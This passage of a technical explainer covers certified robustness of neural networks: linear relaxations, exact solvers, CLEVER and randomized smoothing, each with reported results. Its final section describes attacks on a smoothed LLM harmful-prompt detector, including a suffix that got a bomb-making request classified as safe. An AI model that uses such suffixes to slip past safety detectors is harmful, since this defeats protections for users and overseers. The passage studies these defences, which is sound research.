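Fast-Lin takes shortcuts for speed, such as using a lower line that allows negative relu outputs, which are impossible. A tighter relaxation replaces the two parallel lines with a triangle, in which the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. This is the smallest convex region that contains the relu curve over the given range. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then find the worst margin within these triangles.

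Salman and colleagues prove that the tightest such relaxation gives the best bound any verifier can reach if it relaxes each nonlinear layer separately. The limit also holds for methods that use the problem's dual, an equivalent formulation in which every trial solution yields a valid bound.

They then computed that limit to find out how much the shortcuts had weakened the bounds. This takes two linear programs for nearly every neuron, one for each end of its range, so the team spread the work over 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. For ten images per data set, they compared the certified radii with the distances that the PGD attack found. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distance was still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius.

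The following table shows some of their networks. "Certified training" trains the network to do well on the proof itself. Each gap ratio is the average attack distance divided by the average certified radius, so it differs somewhat from the ranges above, which are based on medians.

| Network | Training | Gap ratio, fast relaxation | Gap ratio, best layer-wise relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.8 |
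| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 | Ordinary | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 2.3 | 2.0 |

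The extra computation helped, especially on the deep network, but left most of the gap. So a faster solver or a better choice of lines would not have closed it either. The ratios don't show whether the remaining gap comes from the relaxation or from PGD, since a weak attack would produce the same numbers.

### Branching and joint constraints

The toy network's true cost is known, so we can tell which bound is loose. The best layer-wise relaxation also cannot prove a lower bound above 1/3, but two kinds of method can.

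Branching splits the problem by whether each unstable neuron is on or off. Within a case every relu is linear, so the calculation is exact. The toy network has four cases:

- Both neurons on: the outputs add up to (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at most 2r.
- Only the first on: the sum is x + y, at most 2r.
- Only the second on: the sum is x − y, at most 2r.
- Both off: the sum is 0.

The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2r in every case, which certifies any radius below the true cost of 0.5. Splitting only the first neuron would not have helped, because when it is on, the line for the second still allows a total of 3r at x = y = r. With n unstable neurons there may be 2ⁿ cases. Practical solvers discard a case as soon as a relaxation proves it safe, and their speed depends mostly on how early that happens.

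A joint constraint covers several neurons at once and requires no splitting. For the toy network, |x + y| + |x − y| equals twice the larger of |x| and |y|, so the two relu outputs add up to at most 2r. Adding this inequality to the linear program removes the slack. Salman and colleagues point to two general methods of this kind. Semidefinite relaxations account for interactions between neurons in the same layer, and a method by Anderson and colleagues relaxes a relu together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The barrier theorem doesn't apply to either method, but neither beats layer-wise relaxation in every case, and both need more complex constraints.

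Weng and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 cost for every relu network with n neurons. The proof encodes a known hard problem, choosing the fewest groups that together contain every member of a population. In its simplest version, each group becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and each member becomes a neuron that turns on when a chosen group contains it. The label flips only when all the neurons are on, so the smallest successful attack is the smallest set of groups. The theorem concerns the worst possible network, and some trained networks are far easier to bound.

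### Exact computation

Tjeng and colleagues turn the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z in the range [l, u] and output h, they introduce a switch a that is either 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z if a = 1 and h = 0 if a = 0, so the program describes the network exactly. A solver certifies the image by proving that the program has no solution within the budget. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle. The exact problem differs from the relaxation only in requiring each switch to be 0 or 1, which is why solving it can take exponential time.

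An older solver, Reluplex, starts from a linear program and splits a relu into its two cases only when necessary. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used it in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) to check how close an attack came to the true minimum distance. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a digit classifier with only 72 hidden neurons, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for ten images. Reluplex then searched between zero and the attack's distance until it had found the minimum to within 0.001.

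In the 38 of 90 cases that finished under ℓ∞, the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's distance. The average was nearly the same for the 81 cases that finished on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The attack was therefore close to optimal on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In the worst of these, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled at a worse point. A small initial step toward the true minimum fixed the problem, but an attacker can take it only by already knowing where that minimum is. Random initial steps did little.

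Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to place an attack and several relaxations around the truth on the same networks. These were tiny digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer, and the distances are ℓ∞ averages over 100 images with randomly chosen target labels:

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin certificate | 0.0309 | 0.0229 |
| Best linear-programming certificate | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
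| Exact minimum | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |

For the two-layer network, the attack's upper bound is 2.6 times Fast-Lin's lower bound. Fast-Lin's bound is too low by a factor of 2.5, and the attack's is too high by a factor of 1.04. For the three-layer network the ratio is 3.5, and the factors are 3.0 and 1.19. The relaxation was by far the looser side in both networks, which is a good reason to suspect relaxations first when a larger, ordinarily trained network shows a wide gap. This is only a suspicion, because the attack already did worse with one more layer and nobody has an exact answer for the large networks.

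Exact minima can also test a defence. On the 35 cases that finished for both of Carlini and colleagues' networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo that increase for those images, networks and target labels, so it is stronger evidence than a record of failed attacks. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the minimum fell, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases are not a random sample, since they include only those that the solver could finish.

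Certificates for larger networks also suggest that adversarial training increases the perturbation an attack needs. For a three-layer digit network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173 after adversarial training. Defensive distillation, an older defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs, raised it only to 0.038. A higher certified radius could partly mean that the network became easier to analyse, so the eightfold rise doesn't measure how much the smallest successful perturbation grew. But 0.173 is more than the 0.148 at which attacks, on average, broke an undefended network of the same shape.

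### How far exact solvers reach

Running time limits these methods. Reluplex can take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons and only five input numbers. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on the small digit networks. Tjeng and colleagues' solver found minimum distances about 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and they applied it to networks with over 100,000 relu units.

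Much of that speed comes from avoiding switches. A stable neuron does not need one, so the solver first tries to prove neurons stable, using interval arithmetic where that is enough and slower linear programs where it isn't. It also computes the ranges only over the changes the attacker may make. On one digit classifier with certified training, at a budget of 0.1, the solver took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent computing the ranges. At least half the images needed no branching. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges over all possible images, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the number of cases rose from about 2 to 650.

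For one MNIST classifier, the solver found an adversarial example within that budget for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others have none. The classifier's worst-case error on the test set is therefore exactly 4.38%, and no later attack within the same threat model can raise it.

A network's size does not reliably predict whether a solver will finish. Salman and colleagues ran the same solver on digit classifiers with only 200 hidden neurons and a limit of one hour per image. Because the table bounds worst-case error, the attack gives the lower bound and the proof gives the upper bound.

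| Training and budget | Error without attack | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best layer-wise relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

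For the ordinarily trained network, 41% of the images remained undecided after an hour each. An unfinished run can still show how much of the gap between the attack and the relaxation is at least due to the relaxation. The adversarially trained network's true error is at most 34.37%, so the relaxation's bound of 61.59% was at least 27 points too high, which is more than half of the 46-point gap.

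These studies date from 2017 to 2019, and verifiers can now handle larger networks than the ones reported there. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers that began in 2020, tests the newer programs on shared benchmarks.

### Training a network to be easy to certify

The solver finished on every network with certified training in that table. Ordinary training isn't designed to make later proofs possible. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound computed from a relaxation. Certified training can reduce this upper bound by making the network more robust or by making the relaxation tighter. The relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, so keeping more neurons stable near the training images can lower the bound. It also leaves fewer switches for an exact solver to resolve.

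Stability may not explain every easy case. Reluplex finished more than twice as often on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, although adversarial training does not use proofs. Carlini and colleagues counted the neurons that switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the two networks and left open why Reluplex finished more often.

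On MNIST, certified training brought the bounds closer together, with gap ratios below 1.5 for the networks whose distances Salman and colleagues measured. It could also make the attack, rather than the relaxation, the looser bound. At a budget of 0.1, the attack understated the true error by 1.1 percentage points and the best relaxation overstated it by 2.8. At 0.3, the attack understated it by 2.6 points and the relaxation overstated it by only 0.3.

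Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 0.1, it doubled the error of the 200-neuron network from 2.05% to 4.09%, while adversarial training at the same budget raised it to 3.33%. The certified network was the more robust of the two, since its exact worst-case error is 14.45% and the solver showed that the other's is at least 16.25%. At larger budgets the loss of accuracy becomes hard to accept. A network trained for a budget of 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits, and one trained for 0.4 misclassifies 68%.

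On CIFAR-10, certified training did less to close the gap. In the small convolutional network, it raised the average certified radius about ninefold, from 0.0085 to 0.078, but it raised the attack's distance almost as much, from 0.020 to 0.157. The gap ratio therefore fell only from 2.4 to 2.0. Adversarial training gave a smaller ratio of 1.4, and it also gave the smallest ratio for the study's three other CIFAR-10 designs. The two bounds can agree closely even for a fragile network, so a small gap ratio does not show that a network is robust.

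Good certified training also does not require a tight relaxation. Salman and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with plain interval arithmetic and, after careful tuning, reached the best certified accuracy at the time. Interval bounds are often very loose on a network trained without them, but training can produce a network on which they work well. This does not help someone who has to certify an existing network.

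### CLEVER and the estimate of a bound

For large existing networks, where proofs gave tiny radii or none, the CLEVER score estimates a radius instead. It uses the same slope argument that gave the tanh curve its certified radius. If the margin at the image is g, and its slope anywhere within distance R of the image is at most L, then no change smaller than both g/L and R can flip the label. L, the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, is hard to compute, so CLEVER samples slopes at random points and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations. This is feasible even for large ImageNet networks.

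Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The argument requires an upper bound on L. If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate of L is too low and the radius is too large, which overstates the network's robustness.

Suppose a margin equals 1 up to x = 0.5, drops in a straight line to −1 at x = 0.501, and stays there. The true cost from x = 0 is 0.5005. If CLEVER samples the slope at 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, there is about a 61% chance that every sampled slope is zero, because the drop covers only 0.05% of that range. CLEVER then gives the largest radius it considers, 1, which is about twice the true cost. Defences with obfuscated gradients have much the same shape, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so the networks that mislead gradient attacks can also mislead CLEVER. If a gradient attack and a CLEVER score agree on such a network,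 they are not independent evidence of its robustness.

Four of CLEVER's creators also worked on Fast-Lin, in which Weng and colleagues describe the CLEVER score as an estimate "without certificates" but defend it as a good one that comes close to the true minimum. On their two small digit networks, CLEVER averaged 0.0428 and 0.0385, while the exact minima averaged 0.0777 and 0.0682. CLEVER's averages were below the exact ones and closer to them than those of any certificate. The score may still have been too high on individual images, however, and neither network was built to hide its gradients.

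Weng and colleagues also turned the idea into a proof with a second algorithm, Fast-Lip, which uses the neuron ranges from Fast-Lin to compute a provable upper bound on L. On the two-layer toy network, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.0270, compared with CLEVER's estimate of 0.0428. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip certified 0.00008 and Fast-Lin 0.00134, while CLEVER estimated 0.0112 and the attack's average distance was 0.0218. CLEVER's estimate for that network is probably closer to the true minimum attack distance, but a defender who needs a guarantee can rely only on Fast-Lin's 0.00134.

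## Proofs for classifiers that vote over randomly altered inputs

On large networks, relaxations certify tiny radii and exact solvers rarely finish. Randomized smoothing, which does not analyse the network, builds a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The vote shares give a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the input to change that label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone when the noise is normally distributed. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. gave smaller radii for the same votes.

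The certificate covers only the voting classifier. The network that casts the votes, the base classifier, may be as fragile as before.

### From a vote share to a radius

Let f be the base classifier and x an image described by d numbers. Smoothing adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each number, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f labels a noisy copy of x as A with probability p > 1/2. If an attacker shifts x by δ, g still returns A if f gives that label to more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

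The proof looks for the base classifier that would do worst:

1. Ignore everything about f except p. Many base classifiers share that vote share, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.
2. For each noisy image z, compare its probability density after the attack with its density before. The ratio is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), so it depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
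3. Give label A to the images with the lowest ratio until their total probability before the attack reaches p. No other region with the same share before the attack has a smaller share after it, because any swap would replace low-ratio images with high-ratio ones. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests.
4. The resulting region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, and its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
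5. After the attack, this classifier gives label A a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius in ℓ2 is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. An attack of size 1 can lower A's share from 99% to 63% at worst, so A still wins. R falls to 0.64 when A's share is 90% and to 0.13 when it is 60%.

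For more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues prove the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p_B is an upper bound on every other label's share. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as they do in their experiments, gives the two-label formula.

The proof does not mention layers, weights or relu units, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence had managed at the time. They trained the base classifier on noisy images, since a network that has seen only clean ones tends to vote badly. Their results on 500 test images were:

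| Noise σ | Correct without attack | ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

A change of ℓ2 size 1 can turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Certifying robustness to larger changes requires more noise, which hides more of the picture and lowers ordinary accuracy.

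### What the tightness theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the bounds p_A and p_B alone. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ > R, some base classifier satisfies these bounds but gives g(x + δ) ≠ A. The linear classifier in step 4 is an example for two labels.

The certificate is tight over all models that share the measured facts. The theorem does not show whether a particular base classifier fails just beyond R, and it usually won't unless it is close to linear. For an exactly linear classifier, smoothing changes no label and the certificate equals the true cost. For example, the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 had an attack cost of 4 at x = (3, 4). With σ = 2, its vote share there is Φ(4/2), or 97.7%, so R is 2 × 2 = 4.

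A curved boundary loosens the bound. For example, if a base classifier on one number returns A between −1 and 1, and we smooth it at x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A gets 95.4% of the votes and the certified radius R is 0.845. The vote flips very close to x = 1, so R is too low by a factor of 1.18.

The loss can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose the base classifier returns A inside a ball centred on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and the ball is just large enough to contain 99% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 2.33σ, as before. But a shift of length t raises the typical squared distance from the centre by only t², so an attacker needs a shift of about 13.6σ to move half the copies outside. That is nearly 6 times the certified radius, although no larger radius can be proved from the 99% alone. Nobody expects a trained network to have a ball-shaped region for each label,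 but the example shows that a certified radius can be this far below the true one without contradicting the tightness theorem.

### The cost of measuring the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to count its votes. From that count they compute a lower confidence bound on p and use it in the formula in place of p. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure returns no certificate. With their usual settings, it has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

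The CLEVER score also relies on random samples, but it estimates a maximum slope and gives no guarantee. A vote share is easier to bound because it is an average, so a region that random noise rarely hits can change it only a little. Standard statistics can therefore bound the sampling error in the vote share for any network.

The sampling does impose a ceiling. If all n copies receive the same label, the best lower bound on p at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At 99.9% confidence the ceilings are:

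| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, has an infinite attack cost, but the largest radius that can be certified for it with 100,000 copies is 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 24 million for 5σ. Sampling has little effect when the vote is less decisive. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, it lowers the certified radius by less than 2%.

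Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a 2018 graphics card. A deployed classifier needs fewer altered copies of each image, because it only has to find the class with the most votes. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may need a change smaller than R. A change slightly smaller than R can push the vote close to a tie without reversing it, and a classifier with a limited sample will then often decline to answer. The certificate rules out a wrong majority in the ideal vote, but it doesn't rule out a refusal.

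### Attacks outside the certified radius

To find out how loose the bound was in practice, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using a version of projected gradient descent. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images when it could change each image by up to 1.5 times its certified radius R, and on 53% at 2R. The gap ratio is therefore at most 2 for about half the images. For the others it could be larger, either because the smallest change that fools the classifier is well above R or because the attack was too weak to find a smaller one.

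Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built a stronger attack by using the certificates themselves. It has two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, no adversarial example lies within the certified radius of the current image. The attack therefore jumps just beyond that radius, in the direction that most reduces the winner's lead.
2. Once the label is wrong, the altered image has a certified radius of its own, and every image within it has the same wrong label. The attack moves back toward the original by slightly less than this radius and repeats the step from the new image, which shrinks the total change.

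They compared the attack with older ones on smoothed classifiers. The following ratios divide the size of the successful change by the certified radius, at σ = 0.5, with the share of images on which the attack succeeded in brackets:

| Data set | Certification-aware attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.82 (90%) | 1.96 (91%) | 4.64 (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.56 (91%) | 1.72 (92%) | 5.32 (98%) |
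| ImageNet | 2.27 (63%) | 3.11 (82%) | 48.5 (53%) |

The certificates are the same in every column, so the attacks account for at least the difference between columns. On CIFAR-10, someone who had run only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have found a ratio above 5 and might have attributed it to the proof. The same attack had come close to the exact minimum on tiny digit networks, so good performance on ordinary networks does not carry over to voting ones.

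The attacks are harder to compare on ImageNet because the ratios include only images on which the attack succeeded, and PGD succeeded on more of them, probably including harder ones. But for 84% of the images on which at least one attack succeeded, the certification-aware attack found the smallest change. With σ = 1.0, its ratios were 1.90, 1.56 and 2.57 for the three data sets, so doubling the noise did not bring the bounds closer together.

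These ratios are small compared with the factors of 4 to 21 between attacks and Fast-Lin on ordinary networks, though the comparison is rough because the networks and norms differ. The remaining factor of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 includes the effects of the boundary's curvature, the confidence bound and any weakness left in the attack. Cullen and colleagues also required the altered image to have its own certificate, so the attack had to alter the image slightly more than was needed to change the label.

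Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates reduces security, and that operators should keep both the certificates and the vote shares secret. Their attack found changes faster than PGD, taking 0.53 seconds instead of 2.17 on CIFAR-10. It reduces search time, but the attack cost is the same whether or not anyone publishes the certificate, and no change it finds lies inside the certified radius of the original image.

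Their other warning, which matters more for a deployed system, is that an altered image can have a large certified radius around its wrong label. A certificate computed on an incoming image therefore shows only that further small changes will not change the label, not that the image is authentic.

### Why the guarantee shrinks in ℓ∞

Most of the attack results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet limit the change to each pixel, while smoothing with normal noise certifies straight-line distance. Moving all d numbers by r produces an ℓ2 change of r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d:

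| | Numbers per image | ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for the usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 for 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.7/255 | 6.09 for 4/255 |

The noisiest ImageNet classifier in Cohen and colleagues' results had σ = 1, so with 100,000 noisy copies of each image it can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 3.81. It could not certify any image at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. At that budget, RobustBench models correctly classify an average of 46.69% of ImageNet test images under AutoAttack. These are different models, so 0% and 46.69% are not lower and upper bounds on any one model's robust accuracy. Still, for this threat model, there is a very large gap between the accuracy that known proofs guarantee and the accuracy that remains under known attacks.

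With normal noise, R/√d is the largest ℓ∞ radius that an analyst can prove from the vote shares alone. Any larger radius includes the change that moves every number by the full amount, and by the tightness theorem, some base classifier with the same vote shares fails at that change.

Choosing another shape of noise doesn't help either, as long as the noise in each number is independent and has standard deviation σ. Consider a base classifier that averages all d numbers and returns A if the average is below some threshold. Averaging reduces the noise to σ/√d, and in high dimensions the average is close to normally distributed whatever the shape of the original noise. An attacker who raises every number by r also raises the average by r. If A had 99% of the votes, it loses its majority when every number rises by about 2.33σ/√d. Any proof based on the vote share must hold for this classifier,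 so it can't certify robustness to a larger change in every number.

Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet with a 99% vote share would require a σ of about 2.6, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Noise this strong makes most pictures unrecognisable to most networks. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because a viewer can average neighbouring pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 pixels for each one in a 56 by 56 version, and averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of 4. The operator can therefore quadruple σ and with it the ℓ2 radius. But √d also quadruples, so the extra pixels alone leave the ℓ∞ guarantee unchanged.

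This limit applies to a method of proof, so networks robust to ℓ∞ changes may still exist. It does not apply to certificates that use the network's internal structure, such as relaxations.

### Certificates that use more information

The tightness theorem assumes that the analyst knows only the vote shares at one noise level. Any further fact that rules out the worst-case linear classifier can increase the radius.

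One such fact is the vote share at a second noise level, which double sampling uses. For the linear classifier with a 99% share at noise σ, raising the noise by 10% lowers the share only to 98.3%. For the ball-shaped classifier in 3,072 dimensions, the same increase pushes nearly every copy outside the ball, so the share falls to almost zero. An analyst who measures a share near zero at the higher noise level can rule out the linear classifier and certify more than 2.33σ. How much more depends on the two measured shares, and each measurement needs its own samples and its own part of the permitted error.

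The simple formula also ignores the runner-up's share. Suppose the winner has 45% of the votes and every rival at most 10%, with σ = 0.5. The two-label formula certifies nothing because the winner lacks a majority, while the full formula certifies 0.29. But the full formula requires estimating many shares at once, and the usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of labels, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, merge the labels that rarely win into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label and the overall permitted error is 0.1%, going from 1,000 labels to four groups raises the ceiling on the radius from 2.99σ to 3.15σ. This gain requires no extra computation, but it is too small to explain the gap between certificates and attacks,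 as Delattre and colleagues acknowledge.

Limiting the slope of the base classifier gives larger gains. The worst-case classifier in the proof jumps from class A to class B at a boundary, whereas a network that outputs probabilities changes gradually. If the network's output can't change by more than L per unit of distance, the worst case becomes a ramp of width 1/L. For noise with standard deviation σ = 0.12, L = 4 and a 90% share of the vote, the certified radius rises from 0.154 to 0.180. The gain disappears when the noise is much wider than the ramp.

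This certificate requires a proven upper bound on L, but Delattre and colleagues only estimate L, using gradient steps to search for steep places. They present the resulting radii as an explanation of the gap, not as guarantees, because Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies here too. How hard it would be to replace the estimate with a proof depends on the network. For a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of 0.25, the estimated slope is 25, while the provable bound from multiplying the layers' slopes is about 3 trillion. For LiResNet, which was designed to have a small slope, the estimate is 7.9 and the bound is 9. A usable certificate of this kind is therefore achievable for networks designed with it in mind, but not for most others.

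Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, change the classifier so that the noise level σ depends on the image. Some images keep their label under heavy noise and others lose it quickly, so the σ that gives the largest certified radius differs from image to image. The original proof does not cover this case, because an attacker's change to the image could also alter σ. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the radius. One smoothed model chooses σ and has a certified radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change. A second model votes on the label with the chosen noise and has a certified radius R_c. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of the two, and the chance of error is at most the sum of the two models' chances of error.

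Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, this method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, by 20.0% at 0.75 and by 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative increases, so a 15.6% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 50% to 57.8%. Predictions take about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing. The method produces a classifier with higher certified accuracy, but its bound for a given classifier and noise level is no tighter than Cohen and colleagues' original.

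### Voting over altered prompts

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, so it can't be altered by adding a small amount of normal noise. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead replace each token, with probability β, with either a blank mask or a random other token. A second model then tries to restore the text, and a detector judges whether the request is harmful. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the share of altered copies judged harmful is above a threshold τ.

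Chen and colleagues bound this share by solving a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity with items of known weight and value. Each possible altered text z is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting z from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting z from the attacked prompt. The total weight in the bag must equal p_A, the share the detector flags on the original prompt. The lowest total value that meets this requirement is the smallest share the detector could flag after the attack. Adding items in increasing order of value divided by weight gives this minimum exactly. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument for a finite list of texts, and for normal noise it gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

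With masks, the calculation is short. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens:

1. The original and the attacked prompt can produce the same altered text only if the masks cover all d replaced tokens, which has probability β^d.
2. Every other altered version of the original has a value of zero, since the attacked prompt cannot produce it. These items have a total weight of 1 − β^d, and they go into the bag first.
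3. The rest of the bag holds texts that both prompts produce equally often. The share after the attack is therefore at least p_A − (1 − β^d), if that number is positive.

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, β^d is 0.01. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original prompt, the proof guarantees only that it flags at least 1% of the copies of the attacked prompt. If it flags 90% of the copies of the original, the proof guarantees nothing, even for one replaced token. For images, a 60% vote is enough for a positive radius, because normal noise around two nearby images overlaps heavily, while two texts that differ in a few tokens have few masked versions in common.

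Chen and colleagues set the threshold low to get useful certificates from such small shares. With β = 0.1, τ is 0.000046, so the detector flags a prompt if more than about 1 in 22,000 copies looks harmful. They made the detector's instructions conservative enough that no ordinary request in their test data reached this threshold. This setting can certify at most four replaced tokens, because 0.1⁴ is above τ and 0.1⁵ is below it.

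On AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, the smoothed detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that the highest possible average is 2.12, so little improvement is possible on these requests. The limit is low because a few replacements can make a request truly harmless. For example, changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so the certified radius of that request must be zero. When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificate rose only to 6.84.

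Attackers usually add text at the end of a request without changing the request itself. The average certified length against such suffixes was 6.41 tokens with β = 0.25. The paper's results give this figure for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, but its abstract gives it for GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues also attacked these defences with an automated search that uses knowledge of the model and can add 20 tokens, about three times the certified average. It broke nearly every defence without randomness on nearly every request. It mostly failed against randomized detectors based on Llama-3-8B, which appeared to be 82% robust with random replacement and 80% robust with masks. Chen and colleagues call these upper bounds extremely loose, because the randomness interfered with their search. They found a better attack by hand. Adding the suffix "do not answer this question" made their masking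 detector classify a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. They conclude that a well-chosen suffix could reduce the measured robustness to zero. Here, too, the upper bound from the automated attack was much looser than the certified lower bound.

That suffix may not count as a successful attack, because a request followed by an instruction not to answer it is arguably harmless. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that certified radii against suffixes should not be too large. As β approaches 1, the detector ignores the suffix, and the certificate becomes infinite. The same is true of a method by Kumar and colleagues that deletes possible suffixes and checks what is left. The lower bound is then correct for the threat model, but the detector also flags text that is harmless only because of its ending.

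The certificate also applies only to the detector that reads the prompt, not to the answer the language model writes. Chen and colleagues considered certifying the answer directly, but with β = 0.25 and two replaced tokens, the proof cannot guarantee that more than 6.25% of the answers are safe. The certificate does not cover attacks that insert or delete tokens within the request, or long prompts that people write in natural language, which include many of the jailbreaks in use.

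The tiny threshold also makes the guarantee hard to use in deployment. Suppose an attacked prompt is just inside the certified range, so that the true share of its copies that look harmful is slightly above 0.000046. A detector that runs 100 copies has about a 0.5% chance of finding at least one that looks harmful, and one that runs 10,000 has a 37% chance. Because the guarantee concerns the exact share, an operator who wants its protection has to run tens of thousands of copies of every prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits practical use and consider simpler defences more practical.

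### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

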